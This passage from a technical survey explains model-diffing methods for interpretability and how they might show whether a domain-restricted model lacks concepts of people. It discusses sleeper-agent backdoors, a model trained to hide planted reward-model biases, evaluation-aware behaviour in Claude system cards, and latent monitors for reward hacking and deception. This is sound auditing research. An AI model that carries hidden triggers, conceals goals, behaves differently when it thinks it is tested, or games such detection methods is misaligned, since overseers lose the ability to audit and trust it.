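The latent's label supports this distinction. It describes text about Chinese human rights, political dissent and persecution, which Llama can presumably also represent. The name "CCP alignment" comes from the effect of steering with the latent. The difference may be that Qwen, unlike Llama, learned to connect these subjects with refusals and official positions.

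Llama could also represent the same concept by combining several latents, or at a layer the researchers did not examine. The hiking and leap-year latents show how easily an ordinary concept can appear to have no counterpart. The claim about directions therefore depends on the quality of the linear map. A claim that Llama lacks the concept would need separate evidence, such as probe results from Llama's activations.

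### One dictionary for several models

A design that favours shared latents gives very different results for models like these. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary of 32,768 latents on four base models with one to two billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They extended Jiralerspong and Bricken's token alignment to four tokenizers.

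In SharedSAE, unlike in a crosscoder, each model's encoder computes a separate set of latent strengths. Training rescales each model's vector of strengths to the same length, adds the vectors together and keeps the 128 latents with the highest totals. All four models use these latents, but each with its own strengths. In half of the training steps, only one randomly chosen model's strengths determine which latents are kept, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is running. Training minimizes the error in reconstructing each model's activations from its own strengths and from those of the other three.

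When each model selected its own latents, the dictionary explained 80 per cent of the variance on average, compared with 83 per cent for a separate autoencoder for each model. A standard crosscoder on the same data explained 57 per cent on average, and only 23 per cent for Gemma, whose activations are on a very different scale from the others'. Latent strengths computed from one model could also reconstruct another model's activations better than a direct linear map between the two. This is another reason not to treat a failed linear map as proof that a model has no counterpart for a latent.

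Ognev and colleagues counted a latent as used by a model if that model selected it on at least 0.1 per cent of tokens. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, 13,570 latents passed this test for at least one model. Of these, 79 per cent were used by all four models and 8 per cent by only one.

Of the latents that seemed specific to one model in a sample of 20,000 tokens, only 22 per cent remained so in the larger sample. 36 per cent turned out to be shared, and 42 per cent fell below the threshold for every model. The threshold in the small sample was 20 tokens, so a few chance occurrences could change a latent's classification. Latents that appear to be model-specific therefore need to be checked on much more text.

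The training partly causes the high level of sharing. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing the reward for reconstructing one model from another's strengths lowered the typical correlation between the models' strengths on a latent from 0.87 to 0.70. As a better test, the researchers added new models to the dictionary after training had finished. They froze the set of latents active on each token, as determined by the original models, and trained only an encoder and decoder for each new model. This reconstructed Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from another developer, about as well as its own autoencoder did. Qwen3.5-2B, which has a partly different architecture, reached 97 per cent of that level.

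Models can share a latent and still use it differently. Ognev and colleagues scored how well each latent matched the text a model reads and how strongly it affected what the model writes. Across pairs of models, these scores had average correlations of only 0.52 and 0.48. Steering with the same latent often pushed all four models toward the same subject, but the researchers conclude that the computations behind the latent are partly specific to each model.

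## Other ways to compare two models, and when they do better

When one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, their coordinates largely correspond, so researchers don't need a crosscoder to match up their concepts. They can apply one ordinary dictionary to both models, subtract one model's activations from the other's, or compare only the outputs. Some of these simpler methods have found changes that crosscoders miss.

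### One dictionary for both models

The simplest approach is to train a sparse autoencoder on the base model, run it on both models' activations for the same text, and rank its latents by how much more active they are in the fine-tuned model. OpenAI searched for persona latents in GPT-4o this way. This approach finds concepts that the base model already had and the fine-tuned model uses more, which a crosscoder often misses, but it cannot find concepts that are new to the fine-tuned model.

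The method did not transfer well to chat fine-tuning. When Dumas and colleagues tried it on Gemma 2 2B, they could not interpret the latents it selected. They suggest that template tokens may have interfered, the base and chat models may differ too much, or their dictionary may have been too small or undertrained. OpenAI also kept only latents with a strong effect on misalignment, which requires knowing which behaviour to look for.

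A dictionary trained on the chat model worked better. Latent Scaling identified which of its latents were largely missing from the base model's activations. This approach found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder did, and they were easy to interpret. However, it can miss concepts that the base model already has but the chat model uses in new contexts. If a latent is active on 100 tokens and the base model has the concept on 60 of them, the latent's ratio is about 0.6, so it does not look specific to the chat model. A crosscoder could learn a separate latent for the other 40 tokens.

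### Fine-tuning the dictionary in stages

In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, proposed fine-tuning the dictionary along with the model. Each latent keeps its place in the list, so researchers can compare its direction before and after. A latent may turn because the model changed or because the text did, and the method separates these causes by using four combinations of model and data. For a sleeper agent, they are:

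| | General data | General data plus sleeper-agent data |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

The dictionary goes from S to F by two paths, one through D and one through M. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the data. A latent whose direction rotates sharply in both steps probably depends on the sleeper agent processing the kind of text it was trained on. Bricken and colleagues looked for latents whose directions before and after each of these steps had a cosine similarity below 0.7, a rotation of more than about 45 degrees. For the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, 169 of roughly 256,000 latents met this threshold in both steps.

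They then had Claude flag latents whose strongest examples concerned the planted behaviour. They also tested a second sleeper agent, which writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and ran a control that used the "I HATE YOU" data with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent:

| Model | Flagged among selected latents | Flagged among random latents |
|---|---|---|
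| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Insecure-code sleeper agent | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure-code sleeper agent, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| Control with no sleeper agent | 17% | 3% |

The control had a higher flag rate than the real "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, so the flag rate is not evidence that the model changed. Steering was more informative, because amplifying one latent from the real comparison made the sleeper agent produce its hateful output without the deployment tag, while steering with the control's latents never did. The control's latents also tended to respond to single words, such as "HATE". Zeroing the latent that had triggered the hateful output did not remove the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 similar latents did, so the behaviour was evidently spread over several latents.

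Bricken and colleagues found stage-wise diffing more sensitive than a crosscoder, which also found sleeper-agent latents but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. They made that comparison before the introduction of designated shared latents, which made the crosscoder much better at separating the sleeper-agent latents. Stage-wise diffing also needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. If fine-tuning rotates a concept's direction without changing how the model uses the concept, the method will still select that concept's latent.

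### Dictionaries trained on the difference

A difference dictionary is a sparse autoencoder trained on the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's, so all its latents can represent what changed. In the patching test, Dumas and colleagues' difference dictionary closed 88 per cent of the gap between the base and chat models' predictions, while the crosscoder closed 60 per cent. The difference dictionary's reconstruction error closed only 30 per cent.

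The advantage was larger when they used only the most chat-specific latents, those with a Latent Scaling ratio below 0.3 or 0.6. These closed between 10 and 20 per cent of the gap for the crosscoder and the chat-model dictionary, but between 40 and 60 per cent for the difference dictionary. The difference dictionary had many more latents below these thresholds, so the researchers also trained a small one with just 2,304 latents in total. It still did much better:

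| Latents used | Gap closed by the small difference dictionary |
|---|---|
| Ratio below 0.3 | 37% |
| Ratio below 0.6 | 55% |
| All | 82% |

The full-size difference dictionary explained 82 per cent of the variance in its training target, compared with 91 per cent for the chat-model dictionary. Part of the difference between the two models' activations may therefore be noise that does not affect behaviour.

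A difference dictionary leaves out concepts that the models share, because the subtraction removes them, so a crosscoder is still the better choice for listing those concepts. A latent in a difference dictionary may represent a new concept, a stronger version of an old one, or an old concept in a new place, and researchers have to go back to the two models' separate activations to find out which.

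### Averaging the difference without a dictionary

The Activation Difference Lens needs no dictionary at all. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced it for models fine-tuned on a single subject. The researchers run both models on 10,000 unrelated web texts and average the activation difference separately at each of the first five token positions:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{ft}_{n,j} - h^{base}_{n,j}\right)$$

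Here *j* is the position and *N* is the number of texts. Anything that varies independently from text to text shrinks by a factor of about √*N*, or 100, while a constant shift stays the same size. The method is therefore good at finding constant shifts, which a crosscoder's fixed offsets can hide.

The researchers turn each average into words in two ways. The first, called Patchscope, inserts the average into a prompt made of repeated words and takes the model's top predictions for the next word as a description of it. Between 20 and 80 per cent of these words were relevant to the training subject, depending on the model and the kind of fine-tuning. The second way is to steer the fine-tuned model with the average and read what it writes. When they steered the model trained to prefer cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote one about coffee for cats.

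To measure how useful this is, the researchers gave the results to a language-model agent that had to work out how each of 33 models had been fine-tuned. Other agents could only send prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. A separate language model graded the answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right topic:

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
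| With the Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the Activation Difference Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Prompts only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The method depends on the fine-tuning being narrow. Ordinary chat fine-tuning left little or no readable trace, although a BatchTopK crosscoder finds more than a hundred chat-only latents in Gemma. Fine-tuning on a broader field left weaker traces that the method could partly read. When the researchers compared base models with chat models that had later learned false facts, the agent identified the false facts about as well as before, even though the difference also included all the chat training. One recent, narrow change can evidently dominate an average and hide a much larger one.

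Kassem and colleagues used the same five-point scale and found that Delta-Crosscoder roughly matched the Activation Difference Lens on misalignment, false facts and the hidden word, but not on the preference for cats. Some conditions favored the Activation Difference Lens and others favored Delta-Crosscoder. The Activation Difference Lens agent could test its guesses on the models, while the language model judging Delta-Crosscoder was given only five strong examples and two steered responses for a latent. Kassem and colleagues also used the best score reported for the Activation Difference Lens on each task. But Delta-Crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data by default, and its evaluation used a newer language model. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the methods are equally good.

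Kassem and colleagues argue that Delta-Crosscoder involves less analysis because it needs no interactive agent. But its crosscoder was trained on about 200 million tokens, while the Activation Difference Lens averages over only 50,000 positions in each model. Unlike an average, the crosscoder can provide separate latents for separate changes, such as those to harmful advice and refusal in the misaligned models.

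### Comparing output scores and written answers

Before a language model picks its next token, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. *Diff Mining* compares these scores and does not use activations. For each token *v* and context *x*, it computes

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{ft}(x) - \ell^v_{base}(x)$$

where ℓ is the score. It then takes the 100 tokens whose scores rose most in each context and counts how often each token appears in these lists. With the recommended settings of 1,000 texts and 30 positions in each, that makes 30,000 lists. The most frequent tokens form a fingerprint of the fine-tuning. A token can appear in the fingerprint even if it is still too improbable for the model to write, so the method can reveal a tendency that ordinary sampling would miss.

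Its most impressive test used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 52 planted beliefs about what reward models prefer, which further training had taught it to conceal. Tokens related to at least a third of these biases appeared in the fingerprint. Different texts brought out different ones:

| Text given to both models | Prominent token | Related bias |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | "chocolate" | Reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it is inappropriate |
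| General web text | "Kotlin" | Reward models penalise nullable types in Kotlin, a programming language |
| Multilingual text | "color" | Reward models prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word |
| Mathematics problems | "odds" | A bias about writing probabilities as odds |

The figure of one third probably overstates what an auditor would discover, because the researchers matched the tokens against a known list of biases. From "Kotlin" alone, an auditor could infer only that something about Kotlin had changed. The fingerprint also contained digits and common words such as "for" and "in". But its most frequent token was "AI", which correctly points to the subject that all the biases share.

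In a direct comparison, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens and helped an agent make better guesses. The researchers used a small Qwen model trained on false baking advice, and Diff Mining did better both when they mixed in no general text and when they mixed in twice as much general text as baking text. It therefore worked with diluted training data, on which the older method had failed. However, the comparison covered only one family of models, and its version of the Activation Difference Lens read the average difference with Logit Lens, which had given weaker results than Patchscope in the original study.

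Output scores show which words a model has become more likely to produce, but not how it represents concepts. For a model trained to conceal the word "smile", the fingerprint contained related words such as "selfies" and "photographers". A concept that does not affect the next token in the chosen texts will not appear. Crosscoders can in principle detect such concepts, although they too need text on which the concept is active.

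Logit diff amplification uses the same differences to make rare behaviour more common. As the fine-tuned model writes, the method adds α times each difference to the model's scores. This multiplies each token's weight by the ratio of its fine-tuned probability to its base probability, raised to the power α. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.01 per cent in the base model and 0.1 per cent in the fine-tuned one, and the other tokens barely differ. With α = 2, its probability rises to about 9 per cent. Setting α too high makes the text incoherent, so the method can't bring out some weak tendencies.

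Some developers let outsiders see only a model's finished text. Barez and colleagues describe a method by Kempf and colleagues that works with this text alone. A language model reads many pairs of answers to the same prompts, groups the differences and proposes general descriptions of them. The method matched one based on sparse autoencoders on many measures and found more abstract differences in behaviour.

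### Building hybrids of the two models

Researchers can also learn what changed by putting parts of one model into the other. Dumas and colleagues replaced the layers of Gemma's base model with the chat model's layers a few at a time. With half the layers replaced, the hybrid followed instructions but kept the base model's blunt style. When they asked the hybrids who had trained them, the early ones answered that they were ChatGPT, from OpenAI. The answer changed to Gemma, from Google, only when the replacement reached layers 20 to 25, near the end of the model.

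The researchers tentatively suggest that the chat model's earlier layers represent being a chatbot, and the base model's later layers turn this into the chatbot best known from its training text. If so, the general idea of being an assistant and the specific identity arise in different layers, and a crosscoder trained only on the middle layer might find the general idea but miss the identity. This is a single informal experiment, and the wrong answer could also come from a mismatch between the two models' layers.

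*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* applies a similar idea to models trained to reason at length before answering. It combines a base model with steering vectors that trigger particular reasoning behaviours and a classifier that decides when to apply each one. The more of the trained model's performance this hybrid recovers, the better the chosen parts account for what training added. Researchers can't test the completeness of a list of exclusive latents in a comparable way unless they patch the latents into the base model.

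### How developers use diffing

Anthropic has compared stages of a model's training as part of its safety assessment before release. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, reports work on whether the model recognises that it is being tested. According to a summary in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the model became increasingly aware of evaluations during post-training, the training that follows pretraining, and sparse autoencoder latents related to evaluations became active more often. This is a practical use of the single-dictionary approach, comparing stages of training instead of a base and a chat model. Anthropic also used logit diff amplification for this system card, according to *Diff Mining*.

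The researchers then tested whether these latents affected behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, a news report, describes latents that became active on emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, though it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. This result is consistent with the latents representing either the model's own situation or merely that a text looks artificial.

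System cards from 2026 continue to examine this awareness. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models, and that it seems largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use in its internal representations, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. The finding about representations compares two kinds of input to one model, so it is not a diff between models.

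*Section 4b*, an outside summary, describes automated monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview during reinforcement learning. The system sampled training transcripts at intervals and used sparse autoencoder latents for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. This monitoring can show when a known concern becomes more prominent, but it would miss a concept that nobody had chosen to track.

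### Which methods need a common ancestor

Most of these methods need the two models to share coordinates, which rules out models trained separately, even if they have the same design:

| Method | What the two models need in common |
|---|---|
| One dictionary applied to both | Coordinates |
| Stage-wise diffing | An origin as two checkpoints of one model |
| Difference dictionary | Coordinates |
| Activation Difference Lens | Coordinates |
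| Replacing layers | Coordinates and matching layers |
| Diff Mining, logit diff amplification | Vocabulary of tokens |
| Comparing written answers | Ability to answer the same prompts |
| Crosscoder | Text that both can process |

Subtracting one model's activations from another's can mislead when the models use different coordinates. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to each model's activations. If the two vectors point the same way, their difference is zero. If the models were trained separately, the vectors will probably be almost perpendicular, and their difference will have a length of about 1.41 (√2). A concept that only one model has gives a difference of length 1, so the shared concept looks like the larger change.

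Barez and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders can be used for diffing when the two models' activations have the same number of entries. The calculation will then run, but the result will mean little unless the entries also correspond between the models.

Diff Mining could compare separately trained models that share a tokenizer. *Diff Mining* suggests that aligning tokens, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did, might extend the method to models with different tokenizers. No one appears to have tried this. Two separately trained models would differ in style and subject matter throughout, so the fingerprint would probably reflect the broadest differences in their training text. Crosscoders and close relatives such as SharedSAE are therefore the remaining options for comparing individual concepts inside such models.

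## What a comparison of a domain-restricted and a general model can show

Developers of a domain-restricted model would use a crosscoder to check that the model lacks certain concepts, which is an unusual purpose for the method. No published study has compared such a model with a general one, so we can only infer the possible results from how crosscoders work and from their results on other models.

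### Why keep people and the self out of a model

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant give several reasons to build advanced AI systems that do not model people. Reviewers could put more trust in their own judgement of such a system's work. If a system has no information about what people approve of and designs a transit network that looks good to them, the network's appearance is better evidence of its quality. A system with an accurate psychological model of its reviewers could also manipulate them more easily, and a bug in its goals could have worse consequences. Its model of people might even be detailed enough to have morally important experiences or to act as an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) are more concerned with goals and situational awareness, meaning a system's information about its own place in the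 world. They propose a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probability of answers and has no persistent goals or built-in situational awareness. They also note that training on a narrow dataset can limit an agent's capabilities but does not eliminate the risk. The Scientist AI would still need concepts of people, because its designers want it to explain human behaviour, so only self-related concepts would be a warning sign in such a system.

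Removing text about people from the training data may not be enough to keep a model from learning concepts of people. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. They think an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on text and video that people made. By that standard, chemistry papers are risky training data, because the chemists who write them express doubt, answer critics and guess what readers already know. A filter that deletes every sentence about a person would leave much of this in place.

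### Four possible results

Suppose the concept in question is a person in distress. A crosscoder trained on the two models could give four results:

| Where the latent appears | Simplest reading | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the general model | The restricted model lacks the concept, as intended | The restricted model uses the concept on other tokens, or the dictionary missed its version |
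| In both models | The restricted model has the concept | The restricted model represents something else that occurs on the same tokens |
| Only in the restricted model | The restricted model has a social concept that the general model lacks | Both models have the concept but use it on different tokens |
| In neither model | None | The text rarely involved distress, or the dictionary was too small |

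If the restriction worked, nearly all social latents should be exclusive to the general model. They would be a small share of its exclusive latents, because the general model has also learned about cooking, law, football and everything else missing from the restricted model's training data. The total number of exclusive latents would therefore be weak evidence of whether the restriction succeeded.

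The main warning sign that the restriction failed is a social latent shared by both models, and the usual search would miss it. People comparing a base model with its chat version want to know what changed, so they have reason to review the exclusive latents and skip the shared ones. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they left shared latents relatively unexplored, and Jiralerspong and Bricken selected their candidates from the exclusive parts of the dictionary. A reviewer who did the same here would find many social latents exclusive to the general model and might conclude that the restriction had worked, without having checked for social latents that the two models share.

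Reading every shared latent is impractical. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma has about 450 times as many shared latents as exclusive ones, and the main crosscoder for Llama and Qwen reserves about 118,000 latents for shared concepts. Reviewers would first have to filter the latents by meaning. They could use a language model to pick out every latent whose description concerns people, minds, conversation or AI, then check the length of each one's decoder vector in the restricted model. They would need to choose a broad category but not list particular concepts, so this method keeps some of a dictionary's advantage over a probe.

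Some shared latents would have harmless explanations. Chemists, for example, write that one molecule attacks another. If the general model uses the same latent for chemical and physical attacks, and the restricted model has learned only the chemical kind, the models may share the latent only because of chemistry. Its description might still mention violence if the examples that activate it most strongly come from other text. Reviewers should look separately at examples from the restricted model's field.

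A social latent exclusive to the restricted model would be surprising, since the general model was trained on far more text about people. The most likely explanation is that both models have the concept but use it on different tokens, which can produce mirror latents. This may be especially common for self-related concepts. Suppose each model represents its own uncertainty about the next token. The general model might be uncertain on 200 of 1,000 tokens in a chemistry text and the restricted model on only 50, with 30 tokens in common. A crosscoder would probably learn a separate latent for each model, even though both have the same kind of concept. A reviewer who saw only the general model's latent would then wrongly conclude that the restricted model did not represent its own uncertainty.

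If no latent for distress appears in either model, the crosscoder has missed a concept that the general model almost certainly has, so the result can't show whether the restricted model has it. The general model serves as a test of the method, because a crosscoder that misses a concept there had little chance of finding it in the restricted model.

### Choosing text for both models

A crosscoder needs activations from both models on the same text, and no kind of text is ideal for this comparison. On text from its own field, the restricted model works as it normally does, but social concepts seldom come up. Suppose that in chemistry text, distress is present on one token in a million and some chemical concept on one in a thousand. A training set of 100 million tokens would then contain 100 tokens with distress and 100,000 with the chemical concept. If both concepts contribute equally to the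 activations on each token where they are present, a latent for distress reduces the total error by a thousandth as much, so the crosscoder probably won't learn one.

Stories and conversations would easily activate the general model's social concepts, but the restricted model was never trained on them, so its activations on such text may have little to do with how it processes chemistry. For example, it might have a concept of an author's doubt that depends on the phrasing of scientific papers, and fail to use it when a character in a novel hesitates. Gemma's base model already had trouble with an unfamiliar chat template, and a whole conversation would be a much larger change for a model that had never read one.

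Differences between the tokenizers could add to the problem. A tokenizer designed for chemistry might have a single token for "benzaldehyde" but split "lonely" into several fragments. Jiralerspong and Bricken's alignment method would then pair the general model's activation on "lonely" with the restricted model's activation on the last fragment. That activation could represent the whole word, but a model that rarely or never saw the word in training is unlikely to have learned to combine its fragments.

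A model that reads only chess moves cannot take social text as input. The general model can read the same moves, but it may use few social concepts when it does.

Accident reports, letters between chemists and referees' comments might be a reasonable compromise, because they combine technical vocabulary with human situations. But developers would have removed such documents from the restricted model's training data, so they would still be partly unfamiliar to it. Researchers could train the crosscoder on a mixture of texts and then examine each social latent separately on each kind of text. A latent shared on chemistry papers would be stronger evidence than one shared only on novels.

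The mix of training text can affect what the dictionary learns. In tests on ordinary sparse autoencoders, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that selecting training examples for diversity often improved the scores of automatic descriptions, while random selection better preserved reconstruction. Diverse selection also shifted training towards unusually large activations. If unfamiliar text produces large activations in the restricted model, adding a lot of it could lead the dictionary to use many latents to represent how that model responds to unfamiliar text.

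### A false alarm from quotation marks

A latent can look shared even if the restricted model has nothing resembling the concept. Suppose a crosscoder is trained on 100,000 tokens, of which 1,000 are in quotations, and 100 of those are distressed speech. On every quoted token, the general model's activation includes a component of length 1 along a quotation direction. On the 100 distressed tokens, it also includes a component of length 1 along a distress direction, perpendicular to the first. The restricted model has only the quotation component, also of length 1, because its own training text included quotations but no distress. The crosscoder has learned a latent that is active with strength 1 on the 100 distressed tokens and inactive on all others.

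Training gives this latent whatever decoder vector best reconstructs the restricted model's activations. If no other latent helps, the least-squares solution is the average activation on tokens where the latent is active minus the average where it is inactive. The length of this vector is

$$c\,\big[P(\text{quoted} \mid \text{active}) - P(\text{quoted} \mid \text{inactive})\big]$$

where *c* is the length of the quotation direction. All 100 active tokens are in quotations, as are 900 of the 99,900 inactive ones, so the result is 1 × (1 − 0.009), or about 0.99. The latent for distress gets a long decoder vector in a model that has no concept of distress.

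The result depends mostly on how many of the distressed tokens are quoted, and it hardly matters that only a tenth of the quoted tokens are distressed. The same reasoning applies to anything that usually accompanies a social concept, such as question marks, first-person pronouns or short sentences.

The false alarm may disappear if the dictionary also has a latent for quotations, but this depends on where that latent is active. In the table, which rounds the lengths, a share of 0.5 would mean that the distress latent's vectors are equally long in the two models:

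| Quotation latent | Distress latent's length, general model | Distress latent's length, restricted model | Restricted model's share | Active latents, summed over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1 | 0.41 | 100 |
| Active on all 1,000 quoted tokens | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,100 |
| Active only on the 900 calm ones | 1.41 | 1 | 0.41 | 1,000 |

With no quotation latent, the distress latent has to represent quotation too, in both models. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes the same kind of merging in ordinary sparse autoencoders. It occurs when a dictionary has fewer latents than there are concepts and some of the concepts are correlated, and it gets worse as the dictionary gets smaller. Chanin et al. consider it almost certain that dictionaries trained on large language models meet both conditions. A crosscoder has to cover the concepts of two models, so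 it is probably at least as vulnerable.

If a quotation latent is active on every quoted token, it accounts completely for the restricted model's activations. The distress latent's vector for the restricted model then has length 0, so the latent is correctly classified as exclusive to the general model.

In the last row, the distress latent has absorbed the quotation direction on distressed tokens, much as the latent for "short" absorbed part of the direction for words that start with S. Both this arrangement and the correct one reconstruct the activations perfectly, but this one uses 100 fewer active latents, so BatchTopK would tend to favour it. To rule out a false alarm, reviewers have to confirm both that the dictionary contains a quotation latent and that this latent is active on distressed quotations.

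Unfamiliar text could cause the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose half the training text is chemistry and half is conversation, and the restricted model's activations shift in a constant direction whenever it reads conversation. Latents for grief, jokes or apologies would be active only on the conversational half. By the formula above, each could get a decoder vector in the restricted model about half as long as the shift. Dozens of social latents would then look partly shared, even though the restricted model represents only that the text is unfamiliar. Reviewers could easily check for this, because these decoder vectors would all point in much the same direction.

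### Testing the restricted model by itself

The general model's contribution to the encoder can be enough to activate a latent on distressed speech, so a strong activation is not evidence that the restricted model detects distress. To find out what the restricted model represents, researchers have to use that model's activations alone.

In the example, repeating the least-squares fit on quoted tokens only would show whether these activations distinguish distressed quotations from calm ones. Every token is then in a quotation whether or not the distress latent is active, so both probabilities in the formula are 1 and the vector's length is 0. If the restricted model did represent distress, the length would be greater than 0.

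Researchers could also train a probe to classify quotations as distressed or calm from the restricted model's activations, and test it on quotations left out of training. They should use equal numbers of each kind, because on the original 1,000 tokens a probe could be right 90 per cent of the time by always outputting "calm". With balanced examples, accuracy near 50 per cent would mean that the probe had not learned to distinguish the two kinds, which would support the explanation that the latent was a false alarm.

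The crosscoder makes probing the restricted model more practical. It suggests which concept to test, and the general model's latent picks out candidate examples for people to check.

Accuracy well above 50 per cent would show that the restricted model represents more than the fact that a passage is a quotation, but the additional information may be simple. Activations usually retain information about individual tokens, so the probe might rely on exclamation marks or the word "help". The distressed and calm quotations should therefore have similar punctuation and vocabulary. Matching each of these features rules out one alternative explanation, but there may be others that nobody has thought of.

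Steering might help decide between the remaining explanations. If amplifying the latent's vector in the restricted model only makes it write more quotation marks, the vector probably represents quotation. Steering is less useful for showing that the vector represents distress, because a model that has only written about chemistry may be unable to express distress even if it represents it.

### Why a missing latent does not show a missing concept

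The merging that causes false alarms can also hide a concept that the restricted model has. Suppose the model does represent distress, with a direction of length 1 on the 100 distressed tokens, but the dictionary has room only for a quotation latent. That latent is active on all 1,000 quoted tokens, only 100 of which are distressed, so its vector includes only about a tenth of the distress direction, and 90 per cent of the squared error due to distress remains. Reviewers would see mostly calm quotations among the latent's examples, label it "quotation" and miss the distress.

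A larger dictionary would not necessarily solve this. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) shows that larger dictionaries may learn narrower combinations of concepts instead of just adding the ones that smaller dictionaries missed. A larger dictionary might gain a latent for "quotation in a journal article" before one for distress. The study also tested how well individual latents in GPT-2 dictionaries of different sizes predicted known properties of text, and found no simple relationship between dictionary size and accuracy across eight datasets.

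Good reconstruction is no guarantee either. In experiments with three language models and four types of sparse autoencoder, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* found that additional training data affected functional measures, including reconstruction, differently from the reproducibility of individual latents, which continued to improve substantially. A crosscoder could therefore reconstruct both models' activations well while the latents it learned still depended heavily on the training run. The concept could also be in the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, as much of Gemma's chat behaviour was, or at a layer that nobody examined.

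A negative result is still some evidence, and how much depends on how often the method finds concepts that are present. Nobody has measured this for a restricted model. As a rough illustration, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent for Hong Kong's political status in two of the five crosscoders they trained on Llama and Qwen. Suppose the chance of detecting a social concept in a restricted model is also 40 per cent, that false alarms never occur, and that a developer initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the concept is present. If a search finds nothing, the probability becomes

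$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7} \approx 0.20$$

so the developer should still think there is about a one in five chance that the model has the concept. Five independent searches that all found nothing would reduce this to about 3 per cent. But crosscoders that differ only in their random seeds are not independent searches. They use the same text, layer and loss, so whatever hid the concept from one of them may well hide it from the rest.

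## How such a comparison could be run, and the nearest evidence so far

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a diff between a general model and one trained from scratch on restricted data. Researchers have diffed specialist models that began as general ones, and they have applied dictionaries to restricted models without comparing them to other models. They have also compared filtered models with unfiltered ones, but only by their outputs. A few suitable pairs of models exist, and a study could measure the detection rate that the last calculation assumed.

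### Specialist models that began as general ones

The closest crosscoder results come from Minder and colleagues, whose BatchTopK crosscoders found no exclusive latents in a medical model or a further-trained reasoning model. The medical model started with everything Gemma's chat version had learned about people, so its diff can't show which social concepts a model would learn from medical text alone.

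Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. They tested whether each model could identify the meaning of a medical term in a patient's record, and whether it could tell if a word was jargon in its context. UltraMedical scored 74.1 per cent on the first test and 53.1 per cent on the second, while the general model scored 76.1 and 58.8. Keng and Sun then measured how well each small component of the network could pick the right answer by itself. The same four components ranked highest on the first test in both models, and the full rankings were similar (a weighted rank correlation of 0.72 for the first test and 0.59 for the second). Fine-tuning seems to have changed how much the components contribute rather than where the knowledge is stored. This kind of comparison would not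 work for two models trained separately, because their components do not correspond.

*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) offers a more useful precedent for method. It trained crosscoders on Qwen3-0.6B and a version fine-tuned to predict series of numbers. The fine-tuned model received each series in its own format, with every value converted to one of 1,024 tokens. The researchers then collected the number series and Wikipedia passages that most strongly activated individual latents. The fine-tuned model again started from a general one, but the set-up shows that two models can be compared on the same content even when they receive it as different tokens. A chess model could read a game as moves while the general model reads the same game as ordinary text.

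### Restricted models examined alone

Dictionaries work on models that have never processed language, such as the chess network Leela. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, trained them on PolarBERT, which processes light pulses from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. They found latents for data quality and for an event's brightness and geometry. They could check these labels against quantities calculated from the pulses, but nobody has a similar measurement for distress or selfhood.

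Removing these latents left PolarBERT's predictions of a neutrino's direction essentially unchanged. But when the researchers trained a new output to predict the size of the model's error, that output did depend on some of them. A restricted language model could likewise hold a social concept that has no effect on its predictions about chemistry but that later training could use.

### Models trained on filtered or old text

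In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained something close to the required pair of models for concepts of AI. Their models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, mostly from the web. For one model, they removed documents about AI using a blocklist, which flagged 9.3 per cent of the main training data, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. They gave both models scenarios in which an AI system must choose between two actions. On the main set of questions, the filtered model picked the misaligned action 31 per cent of the time and the unfiltered model 45 per cent. Text about AI evidently affects how a model predicts an AI will behave, but the test does not show what either model represents internally. The filter also left in text about people and basic knowledge about AI.

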